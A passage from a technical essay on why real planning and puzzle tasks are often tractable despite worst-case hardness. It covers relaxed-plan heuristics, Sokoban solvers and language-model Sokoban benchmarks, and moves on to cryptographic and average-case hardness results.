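Planners also have to identify which available actions bring them closer to the goal. Many of the most successful ones estimate this by solving an easier version of the task, in which anything that becomes true stays true.

In STRIPS, driving the car from A to D makes "the car is at D" true and "the car is at A" false. In the *relaxed* version, the planner ignores the second effect, so the car ends up in both places. The delivery then takes seven actions instead of the nine it really needs. After driving to D and C, the car is at A, C and D at once, so it can load the parcel at C and unload it at D without driving back. The truck saves its return trip in the same way. The planner uses the length of the relaxed plan as its estimate of the distance to the goal.

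The estimate is too low, but it can still guide a planner towards the goal. It falls to 6 when the car reaches D, stays at 6 when the car goes on to C, and falls to 5 once the parcel is in the car. A planner called FF searches outwards from its current state until it finds one with a lower estimate, moves there and starts again. In this task it never has to search more than two actions ahead.

In 2005, Jörg Hoffmann, who developed FF with Bernhard Nebel, examined 30 common domains to find out when this works. In 12 of them, FF's search always reaches the goal in polynomial time if it uses the length of the *shortest* relaxed plan as its estimate. In these domains, a state with a lower estimate is never more than a fixed number of actions away, however large the task.

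That condition is hard to meet. Bylander notes that when actions require and produce only positive facts, finding some plan takes polynomial time, but finding a shortest one is NP-complete. A relaxed task has this form, so FF uses a relaxed plan that may not be the shortest. Hoffmann's theorem therefore shows that these 12 domains have a helpful structure, but it doesn't guarantee that FF is fast on them.

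The method works badly when the ignored effects are what make the task difficult. Suppose two planes face each other on a narrow taxiway with one free segment between them. In the relaxed version, that segment stays free after a plane enters it, so the planes can pass through each other. The estimate looks normal even though neither plane can reach its goal. Hoffmann and Edelkamp point out that such states are possible in Airport but unlikely to be common. If the planes' routes don't overlap, the estimate is exactly right, which is a major reason planners of this kind did well at Munich.

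### Industrial formulas and compression

A planner can also use a satisfiability solver. SATPLAN writes a formula that is satisfiable exactly when there is a plan with a given number of time steps. If there isn't one, it allows another step and tries again. It scaled better than the other optimal planners in the simplest version of Airport. Bäckström and Jonsson caution that the translation into a formula doesn't make planning any simpler in theory, because the formula is exponentially long if the shortest plan is.

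Engineers check computer chips in much the same way, by asking whether a chip can reach a faulty state within a given number of clock cycles. Modern solvers can handle many of these formulas, even when they have millions of clauses, partly because each time a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

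Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that industrial formulas are easier because they are *compressible*, which means that a program much shorter than the formula can print it. If it takes 10,000 clauses to describe one clock cycle of a chip, it takes a million to describe 100 cycles. The formula repeats the same 10,000 clauses with different variable names, so a program can print it from a description of one cycle and the number 100. Nearly all random formulas lack such a short description.

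A compressible instance can still be hard, however. A standard example is the formula encoding the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. A few lines of code can print it for any n, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning most solvers rely on, needs exponentially many steps to refute it. The formula is hard only for certain methods, since a simple counting argument shows that it is false.

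More generally, any program for solving formulas that is slow on some formula of a given length is also slow on a highly compressible one. Suppose the program takes more than n³ steps on some formula of length n. The first such formula in alphabetical order is fully described by that definition, the program's code and the number n. This is also why the average case is as bad as the worst case under the universal distribution, which favours strings with short descriptions.

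Other hard instances can be generated quickly, which answers the objection that no ordinary process would produce such a formula because finding it takes an exponential search. For example, a reduction that turns 100-bit inputs into 10,000-bit Sokoban levels is a short, fast program. Each level is determined by 100 bits, so all the levels are compressible, including the hard ones. Random Sokoban boards are nearly incompressible, yet almost all of them are trivial because some box is stuck in a corner.

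Compressibility alone therefore doesn't distinguish easy instances from hard ones. Regularity makes an instance easier only if the solver can use it, as with a small backdoor or a set of goals that the solver can achieve one by one.

### How the organisers chose the tasks

All this evidence comes from collections of tasks that were put together with existing planners in mind. Hoffmann, Edelkamp and colleagues (2011), in *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, describe how they chose the domains for the 2004 competition. They wanted tasks that were realistic but would also show differences between planners, so they avoided any that were too easy or too hard for the planners of the time. The share of tasks solved therefore reflects the organisers' choices as well as the difficulty of real work. Competitors could also choose which versions of a domain to attempt and keep improving their planners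 while the results were coming in.

Simplifying an application to make a benchmark can also remove what made it realistic. The competition organisers started from five real or potential applications, but few developers were willing to share theirs, and the planning language could not express everything. The Airport domain kept most of its structure, but a domain about pumping oil products through pipelines lost so much that the organisers thought they could just as well have made it up. The simplest version of a lift-control domain from an earlier competition was also unrealistic, because the planner could tell passengers when to get in and out.

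The early collections were also rather uniform. Five of the seven domains in the first competition were variations on transport, where a planner can often succeed by achieving one goal at a time. Hoffmann and colleagues note that much of heuristic planners' spectacular performance seems to come from structural similarities between the traditional domains.

According to Helmert, Jussi Rintanen took this criticism furthest. Rintanen compared planners on random tasks near a phase transition, where hard instances are common. A satisfiability-based planner vastly outperformed FF and LPG, the reverse of the usual ranking on competition tasks. He concluded that the competitions had led researchers to focus on heuristics that are of limited use on hard problems.

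Helmert replies that if random tasks rank the planners differently, the random tasks may be the unrepresentative ones, because the competition domains, though they may be crude, are the closest available approximation to real applications. Bylander had earlier studied a different distribution of random planning tasks and found that a very simple method solves most of them. It reports that no plan exists if some unmet goal is not the effect of any action, and otherwise keeps applying actions that increase the number of goals achieved. Helmert considers this method useless for any interesting application.

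Helmert thinks the truth lies between the two positions, and concedes that testing a planner on the tasks that inspired it is dangerous. FF's method for ordering goals came from a domain about stacking blocks, and Fast Downward's heuristic came from transport domains. FF also did well on domains that competition organisers introduced after it was designed, so what it exploits is not confined to the tasks its developers had seen. But the organisers chose the sizes of these newer tasks, like those of the earlier ones, to suit the planners they expected to enter.

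## What Sokoban solvers and learned agents achieve

Planning competitions kept changing their tasks to suit new planners, so it is hard to tell how much the planners improved. Sokoban researchers, by contrast, have tested their programs on the same 90 levels since the 1990s. This collection, called XSokoban, has levels with between 49 and 181 floor squares. Sokoban's worst-case complexity hasn't changed either, so any progress on these levels must have come from better methods or faster computers.

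### The record on 90 levels

Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta wrote one of the first strong solvers, Rolling Stone (1997–2001), which solved 57 of the 90 levels. According to Meger's *XSokoban* (2025), Yaron Shoham's Festival (2020) was the first published solver to solve all 90. Sokolution, Takaken and Curry can now do so too. In tests with a limit of ten minutes per level, Festival, Sokolution and Takaken solve every level within two minutes, and YASS solves 89 levels. Curry had 24 hours per level.

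Faster computers explain little of this. Rolling Stone could examine up to 20 million positions per level, which took one to three hours on a processor of the time. When Junghanns and Schaeffer raised the limit tenfold, Rolling Stone solved only two more levels. Festival's first complete run took 229 seconds for all 90 levels and examined fewer than 78,000 positions in total, though it does much more work on each position.

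### How Rolling Stone got from 0 to 57

In *Sokoban*, Junghanns and Schaeffer report how many levels the solver Rolling Stone solved after each improvement. The program calculates a lower bound on the number of pushes any solution needs and searches for a solution within that limit. If there isn't one, it raises the limit and starts again. It abandons a position when the pushes made so far, plus the lower bound for the rest, exceed the limit, so a better lower bound cuts off more of the search.

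| Technique added | What it does | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Assigns each box to a different storage square and adds up the distances | 0 |
| Position memory | Avoids searching the same position twice | 5 |
| Move ordering | Tries promising pushes first | 4 |
| Deadlock tables | Looks up small arrangements known to be hopeless | 5 |
| Tunnel macros | Pushes a box right through a tunnel as one move | 6 |
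| Goal macros | Pushes a box from the entrance of the storage area to its final square as one move | 17 |
| Goal cuts | Ignores other moves when a box can go all the way to storage | 24 |
| Pattern searches | Finds groups of boxes that get in each other's way | 48 |
| Relevance cuts | Skips most pushes unrelated to the recent ones | 50 |
| Overestimation | Allows estimates that may be too high | 54 |
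| Random restarts | Restarts a slow search with a different order of moves | 57 |

Junghanns and Schaeffer estimate that matching made the search more than 10^15 times smaller than it would have been using only each box's distance to the nearest storage square. The program still couldn't solve any level after searching a billion positions.

Goal macros helped much more because many levels have all their storage squares in one room. The program computes in advance the order in which to fill the room, so it no longer has to consider how each box gets from the entrance to its place. This reduced the search on one level from more than 20 million positions to 333, but it also means the program can miss solutions.

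The largest jump came from pattern searches. Suppose that this is the top of a larger warehouse:

```
##########
#   $$ ..#
#   @    #
#        #
```

Here . is an empty storage square and @ is the keeper, who has just pushed the left box up against the wall. The squares of the top row are numbered 1 to 8, so the boxes are on 4 and 5. A pattern search checks the push as follows:

1. It removes every box except the one that has just moved, and looks for a solution. The keeper can push this box right along the wall to the storage square on 7.
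2. On the way, the box would pass over square 5, where the real level has another box. The program adds that box and searches again.
3. This time there is no solution. The two boxes are side by side against a wall, so neither can ever move, as in Culberson's reverser.

The program stores the pair as a deadlock and from then on rejects every position that contains it, wherever the other boxes are. If the level has eight more boxes and 40 other squares they could occupy, this short proof rules out about 77 million arrangements.

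Rolling Stone had failed to solve level 53 after searching 20 million positions. With pattern searches, it found a 186-push solution after 22,310 positions, all but 159 of them in the pattern searches. The method works when a position is unsolvable for a local reason involving only a few boxes. In one of Culberson's levels, a position may be unsolvable even though every room looks fine on its own, because the machine the level simulates will never accept its input.

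### Festival's features

Rolling Stone judges a position by one number, its estimated distance from the solution. Shoham and Schaeffer, in *The FESS Algorithm*, describe how Festival uses four:

- the number of boxes already in storage, counted in a packing order that the program works out beforehand,
- the number of separate regions into which the boxes divide the floor,
- the number of passages between rooms that boxes obstruct,
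- the number of boxes in areas that packing will soon close off.

Festival groups together all positions with the same four numbers. It visits the groups in turn and tries the most promising new move from each, so it still searches from positions that have improved in only one respect. On level 5, for example, the solver first pushes one box up and another down. Neither push stores a box, but together they let the keeper reach other boxes and start packing. When Shoham and Schaeffer gave the program only the packing count, it solved 70 levels instead of 90.

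Festival also searches in larger steps, treating any series of pushes of the same box as one *macro move*. The 97 pushes that solve level 1 become nine macro moves. The first three open up the board, and the other six each put a box into storage. Seven hand-written rules, called advisors, each select at most one macro move in a position, and the program tries those first.

Roughly speaking, 12 possible pushes at each point give more than 10^104 sequences of 97 pushes, while seven recommended moves at each point give about 40 million sequences of nine moves. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the number of moves, but the solution now takes only nine. Festival examined 12 positions to solve this level.

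The hardest level for Festival was 29, which took 50 seconds and 25,819 positions. To solve it, the keeper has to pass through positions where the boxes divide the floor into more separate areas than they do at the end, so the features steer the search away from the solution. Festival discards a move only after proving that the move leads to a dead end. With unlimited time and memory, it would therefore solve every solvable level, but if P ≠ PSPACE, it can't solve all of them in polynomial time.

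Festival's solutions are also about 18% longer than the best known ones. Shortest solutions are harder to find. In Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Push-Optimal Test Suite*, Sokolution finds a solution with the fewest pushes for only 72 of the 90 levels, with ten minutes allowed per level. As in the planning competitions, solvers succeed partly because any working solution counts.

### Levels that still defeat the solvers

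XSokoban is a narrow test. Meger points out that all its levels put the storage squares in a corner or a single room, and that solvers often have special methods for this layout. Sokoban Solver Statistics' *Open Test Suite* (2025) covers 10,083 published levels in many styles. At least one of four solvers solved 9,760 of them (97%) within ten minutes, leaving 323 unsolved in that time.

Many of the failures come from a few collections. All four solvers failed on 34 of the 100 levels in the Sokodeal set, 23 of the 48 by Zbigniew Kornas and 12 of the 35 in the Haikemono set. Festival solved all 2,054 levels by Kevin B. Reilly. Meger adds that large levels, and even many medium-sized ones, are still too hard for solvers.

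Different solvers fail on different levels. Festival left 447 levels unsolved, but the other three programs together solved 124 of those. Each of the three levels in a set called The Solvers Unsolvable has now been solved by at least one program. These results are consistent with the hardness theorem, which doesn't imply that any single level is beyond every solver.

A solver's failure to solve a level in ten minutes on a desktop computer is weak evidence that no method can solve it. In 2020, Sokolution still failed on nine XSokoban levels and Takaken on four, but both now solve the whole set.

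### Programs that learn

Programmers hand-coded most of the knowledge in these solvers, and the results were poor without it. Junghanns and Schaeffer tried Blackbox, a general-purpose planner that had won a prize for speed in 1998. It took 90 seconds to solve a level with two boxes and only 903 possible box arrangements. Rolling Stone took less than a second to solve level 1, which has six boxes and about 20 million possible arrangements. A general agent would have to acquire such knowledge for itself.

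In 2017, DeepMind presented neural networks that played Sokoban. Shoham and Schaeffer wrote in 2020 that people were still better at the game than any such system. *Solving Sokoban with Forward-backward Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned from a small number of practice levels. It did much better than earlier learned agents that had to handle new levels, and was competitive with the best hand-built solvers. The agent also searches backwards from the solved position and uses what it finds as hints for the forward search. Shoham explains in *Festival* that the program now includes a search of this kind alongside its original one.

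Feng, Gomes and Selman (2020) trained networks on one hard level at a time. Their program first practised on versions of the level with only two of its boxes, then on versions with more boxes as it improved. According to *Solving Sokoban with curriculum learning*, this took 24 hours per level on a machine with five graphics processors.

Shoham's Curry follows the same curriculum without neural networks. It stores solutions to the easier versions. In a new position, it finds the position in each stored solution that has the most boxes on the same squares, and notes which move came next. It then chooses a move at random, favouring those that came up most often. An early version solved 73 of the XSokoban levels in an hour each on a single processor core.

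Curry starts with only the rules and the winning condition, but after practice it tends to fill corners and back walls first, as a good player would. Shoham suggests that the method works when a level's parts are fairly independent, because most practice versions then contain the same obstacle and teach the same way around it.

Practice on easier versions of a level can also mislead an agent. On level 5, pushing a certain box left opens up new space, but it makes the level unsolvable unless at least one of two other boxes is missing. Curry kept succeeding on versions where one of them was missing, so it became more and more likely to make that push and then failed on the full level. Shoham corrected this by giving Curry a fixed set of practice boards and making it solve 95% of them before it could move on.

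### Language models on easy levels

When a language model fails on a level, it may have lost track of the board and planned from the wrong position, or it may have tracked the board correctly but not searched far enough ahead. The level may also be intractable, meaning that no method could solve it with the time and memory available. Only intractability would support the argument that hard problems limit capable agents, and it can't explain a failure on a level that a simple program solves.

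*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) uses levels that need no search. Each is a corridor one square wide, with the keeper at one end, the storage square at the other and one box in between, so the solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors come in 20 lengths, from 5 to 100 squares, with four orientations of each. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B tried every level eight times and had to write out the exact sequence of moves.

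The models did well on short corridors, but their accuracy fell steeply once the solution was longer than about 25 to 30 moves, and they almost always failed on the longest corridors. Monti and colleagues mainly blame miscounting. If a model had a 2% chance of a counting error at each square, it would get 82% of 10-square corridors right, 55% of 30-square corridors and 13% of 100-square corridors.

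Monti and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini describe the level in a standard planning language and used a planner, such as Fast Downward, to find the plan. Results improved only modestly. The descriptions had faulty syntax in just seven cases. More often they were well formed but didn't match the level, so the planner returned a plan that stopped short of the storage square. Because the planner did all the searching, the remaining failures came from misreading the board. In an early version of the paper, the researchers inferred a fundamental constraint on planning ahead. In the published version, they describe errors that build up while the model writes its answer in one pass.

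Those models date from 2025. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested newer ones in November 2026 on 225 small levels with one to three boxes. They also tested separately whether a model could predict the result of one move, keep track of the keeper over 5 to 20 moves, and find its way through a maze without boxes. These are the results when the models received the boards as text:

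| Task | GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the result of one move | 98.2% | 100% |
| Give the keeper's position after 5–20 moves | 86.7% | 99.2% |
| Solve a Sokoban level in one answer | 66.2% | 80.0% |
| Solve a Sokoban level in turns of up to three moves | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| Solve a maze in turns of up to three moves | 96.4% | 100% |

Errors in tracking the board explain part of GPT-6.1's result, since it did much better when it saw the updated board after every turn. But Gemini 3.8 Flash made almost no tracking errors and still failed on 16% of the levels when it saw the board regularly. Across both models, with boards shown as text or images, 140 attempts with regular board updates failed, and 131 of them ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. Neither model had much trouble with mazes, where a wrong move can be reversed. The remaining weakness is therefore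 in looking ahead before an irreversible push.

Zhang and colleagues solved all of these levels with a breadth-first search, which tries every possible first push, then every possible second push, and so on, so none of the levels is intractable. A model that could write and run such a program would only need to copy the board into it correctly.

Weaker models fail at earlier stages. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, solved 32.4% of the levels from text but only 5.8% from images. Zhang and colleagues then trained only its vision component to read boards, without practice at solving levels, and its score on images rose to 20.4%. Most of its remaining failures were deadlocks. Training the language component on a solver's solutions to 8,000 levels taught the model to reproduce solutions but not how to find them, and its score on text fell to 18.7%.

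Language models have done better on more varied planning tasks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Corrêa and colleagues in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA, a strong general-purpose planner, on standard benchmarks.

### Language models that write the solver

A language model can also write a single program that can be reused on every level. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro for a function that estimates the distance to the goal in any task of a given domain. They wanted a planner to be able to reach the goal by always moving to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate, without backtracking. They tested this on small training tasks. Whenever the planner got stuck, they sent the model the state where it happened and asked for a better function.

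Across ten domains, the resulting functions solved an average of 623 out of 900 larger test tasks within five minutes each. A standard search with FF's heuristic, which ignores what actions undo, solved 298. The gain was smallest in Sokoban, where the new functions solved 30 of 90 tasks and FF's heuristic solved 29. The model also took the most attempts in Sokoban, about nine on average.

The planner never got stuck in a Sokoban test task; every failure was a time-out. Pereira and colleagues point out that finding a function that keeps the planner from getting stuck on a single task is as hard as solving the task, so the computation saved in the planner's search has to go into the function instead. Calculating the function's estimates probably took most of the five minutes allowed.

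These time-outs fit the hardness argument better than the failures in corridors do, because the planner had the correct position and a reliable guide and still ran out of time as the levels grew. But the experiment tested only a few programs with a short time limit, and Festival's history shows how much a better method can change the results.

### What makes a level hard for people

Sokoban levels that are hard for people are often easy for computers. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Human Problem Solving*, recorded 785 hours of play by almost 300 people on 35 online levels. The levels were similar in size and had four boxes each, but the median solving time ranged from about one minute for the easiest to nearly an hour for the hardest. Each level had only a few thousand reachable positions, which a computer can search almost instantly.

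The number of positions in a puzzle didn't predict how long people took to solve it (the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero). The length of the shortest solution was only a slightly better predictor, at 0.30. People were good at avoiding hopeless positions, which made up 74% of all positions but only 15% of playing time.

A measure of how well a level splits into parts predicted solving time better. Jarušek and Pelánek divided a level's four boxes into two pairs and split solutions into stretches in which the player pushes boxes from only one pair. They counted the fewest stretches a solution could have, using the division that gave the lowest count. One level needed only two stretches, so a player could finish with one pair before touching the other, and the median player solved it in about three minutes. A similar-looking level needed seven and took almost 54 minutes. The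 measure's correlation with solving time was 0.63, or 0.82 when they compared only the rankings.

Planners that achieve one goal at a time also depend on tasks splitting into parts, and so does Curry. When a small level doesn't split, a computer can still try every possibility, but a person can't. Jarušek and Pelánek note that people can solve some larger levels that the best programs of the time could not.

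### Which levels get published

People design published Sokoban levels to be hard, which should count in the solvers' favour. They deliberately put boxes in the way, whereas a real warehouse has aisles so that workers can reach the goods. Random boards would be a much weaker test because most contain a box that can never move.

But composers also want players to finish. A level whose shortest solution takes 2^100 moves would be useless as a puzzle. When a composer builds a level around an idea that a player can discover, a program may discover it too. The collections therefore leave out many of the worst cases, so we can't infer from a 97% success rate on them how common hard levels would be among tasks that nobody designed.

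Developers have also adapted their solvers to the test collections. They have worked on the same 90 levels for more than two decades, and goal macros and packing orders suit the storage rooms that level designers like. Helmert saw the same problem in planners tested on the tasks that inspired them. The larger test's 10,083 levels reduce the problem but don't remove it, since developers can study those levels too.

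The collections also leave out levels that have no solution. The hardness theorem is about deciding whether a level can be solved, and answering "no" may require a program to rule out every possible line of play. In a published level, a solution exists and the program only has to find it. A robot rearranging a crowded warehouse may face a task that has no solution, so it may have to decide when to stop looking.

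## Tasks whose ordinary inputs are hard

Planners and Sokoban solvers succeed largely because the tasks people give them have structure that a program can use. Cryptographers try to design ciphers without such structure. A cipher is useful only if nearly every key its users draw is hard to find, so its ordinary inputs are meant to be hard. Cryptography is the best evidence for the premise that agents meet hard instances, and Adams appeals to it.

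### Ciphers and random keys

RSA, a widely used cipher, relies on the difficulty of factoring. A user's computer picks two random primes of about 300 digits each and publishes their product as part of a key. Anyone who recovers the primes can read messages encrypted with that key. Multiplying the primes takes a tiny fraction of a second. By 2020, the largest such product that anyone had publicly factored had 250 digits, and the work would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years.

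Worst-case hardness alone is not enough for cryptography. If 1% of keys were easy to break, a service with 100 million users would expose a million of them. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, which is NP-complete. The owner of a key had to be able to decrypt messages, so they started from an easy list and disguised it. In 1982, Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise, which showed that the instances the cipher produced were easy even though the general problem is NP-complete.

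Factoring also yields hard formulas for satisfiability solvers. A programmer can write out the circuit that multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers, fix its output to a user's public number and leave the inputs open. Every satisfying assignment then gives two factors. The circuit needs about a million single-bit multiplications and a similar number of additions, so the formula has nearly 20 million clauses. Solvers can handle some industrial formulas of that size. This formula is just as compressible as those, since a short program can print it from the 617 digits of the public number. But standard solvers become very slow on products of around 30 digits, which a dedicated factoring program can factor in under a second.

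Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the translation, because an agent that recognised the formula as a factoring problem could use number theory instead of searching through clauses. Recognising the problem still would not let the agent factor a 617-digit product with any published method for ordinary computers. But factoring is probably not NP-hard, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. The difficulty of factoring is an assumption that P ≠ NP would not imply.

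### From every table to random tables

For some problems, theorists can prove that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. The simplest example is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 when a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give everyone a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

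Suppose that a program computes the permanent correctly for most tables but fails on the one we care about, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). We keep only remainders after division by 11, so every entry is between 0 and 10. The correct answer is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. We can get it from the program without asking about this table:

1. Choose a random table R, for example with rows (5, 7) and (2, 9).
2. Add R to the original table once, twice and three times. The remainders give three new tables, with rows (6, 9) and (5, 2), then (0, 5) and (7, 0), then (5, 1) and (9, 9).
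3. Ask the program for their permanents, which are 2, 2 and 10.
4. Work back to the original. If we add R to the table t times, the permanent is a quadratic function q(t), and every quadratic satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). So the answer is 6 − 6 + 10 = 10.

Each of the three new tables is uniformly random on its own, whatever table we started from, so the program has only its usual small chance of error on each.

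The same method works for an n-by-n table with n + 1 questions, because the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in t. If we replace 11 by a prime larger than n × (n − 1) × ... × 1, the remainder is the full count of job assignments. A 100-by-100 table needs 101 questions, so if the program errs on fewer than one random table in 1,010, the method gives the right answer for every table at least nine times in ten. Repeating it with new random tables makes the risk of error negligible. Jin-Yi Cai, A. Pavan and D. Sivakumar later extended this result to programs that are right on only a small share of tables, as long as that share shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in n.

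This property is called *random self-reducibility*. It implies that if the permanent is hard to compute for some tables, it is also hard for random ones, whereas most random Sokoban puzzles are easy.

Theorists can now prove some of that hardness without assumptions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that no polynomial-size circuit made only of additions, multiplications and constants computes the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. According to Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's lower bound on the circuit's size grows like the exponential of (log n)^(4/3), which is faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2^n, the approximate size of the best known circuits. The theorem doesn't cover programs that manipulate individual bits, so it doesn't settle P versus NP, though it raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

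### Ajtai's theorem for lattices

The permanent doesn't make a good cipher, because nobody knows how to build a secret key into it. In 1996, Miklós Ajtai proved a similar theorem for a lattice problem that cryptographers could use. A *lattice* is the regular grid of points in n dimensions that we get by adding and subtracting n given vectors in every whole-number combination. The given vectors may be long and point in nearly the same direction, which makes it hard to find a short vector in the lattice when n is in the hundreds.

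Ajtai's random problem looks quite different. It gives a list of random columns, each with n numbers between 0 and q − 1, and asks for a small combination of them that adds up to zero when we keep only remainders after division by q. With q = 11, for example, the columns (3, 5), (7, 9) and (1, 8) add up to (11, 22), which counts as zero. Ajtai showed how a program that often solves random lists could find short vectors in any lattice at all. A later version of the method, slightly simplified, goes as follows:

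1. Take n fairly long vectors of the lattice. They span a cell, and copies of the cell fill the whole space.
2. Take many random steps from points of the lattice. Make them short, but long enough that each is almost equally likely to end anywhere in its cell.
3. Divide each side of the cell into q parts, which cuts it into small boxes. The address of the box where a step ends consists of n random numbers between 0 and q − 1.
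4. Use these addresses as the columns of a random list, and ask the program for a small combination that adds up to zero.
5. Combine the steps in the same way, with a small correction for where each one ended inside its box. The result is a vector of the lattice, and it is usually shorter than the ones at the start. Repeat with the shorter vectors.

The process stops when the vectors are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. If finding vectors this short is hard for even one family of lattices, random lists are hard too.

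Oded Regev proved a related theorem in 2005 for *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem on which many newer ciphers are based. An LWE instance is a set of random linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong, and the task is to find the secret numbers that nearly satisfy them. Elimination, the method taught in school algebra, would solve the equations quickly if they were exact, but each step makes the errors larger until they hide the answer.

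These theorems transfer hardness from the worst case to the average case, but they assume the worst-case hardness, and what they assume is weaker than NP-hardness. Dorit Aharonov and Regev showed that when the shortest length only has to be approximated to within a factor of about √n or more, both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. If such a problem were NP-hard, unsatisfiable formulas would also have short proofs, which theorists do not expect. Ajtai's method needs a factor larger than √n, so it almost certainly does not start from an NP-hard problem.

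### Why NP-complete problems lack such a theorem

Nobody has found a reduction like these for an NP-complete problem. Because the permanent is a polynomial, we can compute it for any table from its values on random tables. Satisfiability has no such algebraic structure. Changing a few clauses at random can change the answer, and the answers for the changed formulas don't determine the original answer.

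There is also a more general obstacle. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow showed that such a reduction would give short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable. Suppose that a reduction turns any formula into ten random questions about some NP problem, and decides from the answers whether the formula is satisfiable. Suppose also that 40% of the random questions have the answer "yes". A checker could then use an untrusted helper:

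1. The checker runs the reduction 10,000 times, which gives 10,000 versions of each of the ten questions, and sends them all to the helper.
2. For each "yes", the helper must supply a short proof. The helper can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes".
3. Chance makes the true number of "yes" answers to each question fall between about 3,850 and 4,150. The checker rejects the helper's answers if any question has fewer than 3,850 proofs.
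4. A helper who passes has lied at most about 300 times on each question, so at most about 3,000 of the 10,000 runs contain a lie. The majority of the runs give the right result.

The checker needs the 40% in advance, which a small table for each formula length can provide. If short proofs of this kind existed, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which is unlikely. Buhrman and Hitchcock found that NP-hard sets with too few members would have the same consequence.

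In this argument, each question's distribution must be the same for every starting formula. In 2003, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan removed that condition by proving that the hierarchy would also collapse if the distribution depended on the formula, provided that the reduction worked with any solver that is right on most instances. Their result covers every NP problem and every samplable distribution, but only reductions that fix all their questions before any are answered. A reduction whose later questions depend on earlier answers might still exist, as might a proof that uses the solver's code.

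The barrier therefore leaves open whether NP-complete problems are hard on average. It explains why cryptographers have to assume that factoring or lattice problems are hard instead of deriving this from P ≠ NP.

### A hard distribution of Sokoban levels

The barrier does not apply to PSPACE, because the helper would need a short proof of each "yes" answer, and PSPACE problems may not have such proofs. Feigenbaum and Fortnow observed that some PSPACE-complete problems are random-self-reducible. We can use one of these problems to build a distribution of hard Sokoban levels.

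The answers to any PSPACE-complete problem on inputs of n bits form a table with 2^n entries, each 0 or 1. Some polynomial agrees with the table on every input made of 0s and 1s, and can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, if the table shows whether exactly one of x and y is 1, the polynomial is x + y − 2xy. At x = 5 and y = 7, it equals −58, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 11.

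The polynomial has degree at most n, so, as with the permanent, a program can recover its value at any input from its values at n + 1 random points. The program can also calculate each value using polynomial memory, by adding up 2^n terms one at a time. The question "is the third binary digit of the value at this point a 1?" is therefore in PSPACE, and Culberson's reduction turns it into a Sokoban level.

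We draw a random level by choosing a random point and a random digit, then applying the reduction. Suppose n = 100 and we keep remainders after division by the prime 103, so each value has seven binary digits. Recovering one answer to the original problem takes 101 points, and therefore 707 levels. If a fast algorithm errs on fewer than one in 7,070 of the random levels, the probability that all 707 answers are right is at least 90%. We would then have a fast randomised algorithm for the original problem, and therefore for every problem in PSPACE.

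BPP is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve. So if PSPACE is not contained in BPP, then for infinitely many n, every efficient algorithm errs on at least about one in 10 × (n + 1) × d of these levels, where d is the number of digits. Interpolation methods that tolerate some wrong answers can raise this lower bound to a share that does not shrink as n grows.

This is much stronger than showing that hard levels exist, or that each one can be disguised in many ways. A short program generates these levels, and no efficient algorithm does well on them. They are still a vanishing share of all boards, because they lie in the image of a reduction, so the small size of that image is a poor argument against the third premise. How well an agent can do depends on whether its tasks come from such a distribution, and the tasks in an ordinary warehouse don't.

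The composer of one of these levels doesn't know whether it has a solution, so it would make a poor puzzle. A composer who wants a known solution can pick two secret primes and build a level in which the keeper's choices encode two numbers, and the last box can reach storage only if those numbers multiply to the primes' product. The composer can write down a solution of reasonable length, but finding one without knowing the primes is as hard as factoring the product. The earlier point that a program may also discover the composer's idea in a published level therefore doesn't apply to a level like this.

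A small product in such a level would defeat an ordinary Sokoban solver, but an agent that understood the devices could read off the number and factor it. To stop that agent too, the composer would need a product of hundreds of digits and about a million multiplication devices, far more than would fit in an ordinary level.

### Opponents, locks and games

An opponent can look for inputs on which a particular program fails. In 2003, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that attackers could slow down network software by sending it data chosen to trigger the worst case of its lookup tables, which are almost always fast on ordinary data. Programmers responded by adding a secret random number to the lookup rule, so that outsiders could no longer tell which data would slow the tables down.

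Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2005 that, if P ≠ NP, an opponent can do something similar to any polynomial-time program for satisfiability. Roughly, the opponent gives the program a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the program fails on some satisfiable formula of length n. When such a failure exists, the program either finds a solution, which encodes a formula it fails on, or finds none and so fails on the opponent's formula. P ≠ NP implies that such failures exist at infinitely many lengths, so the opponent can keep using this method as n grows.

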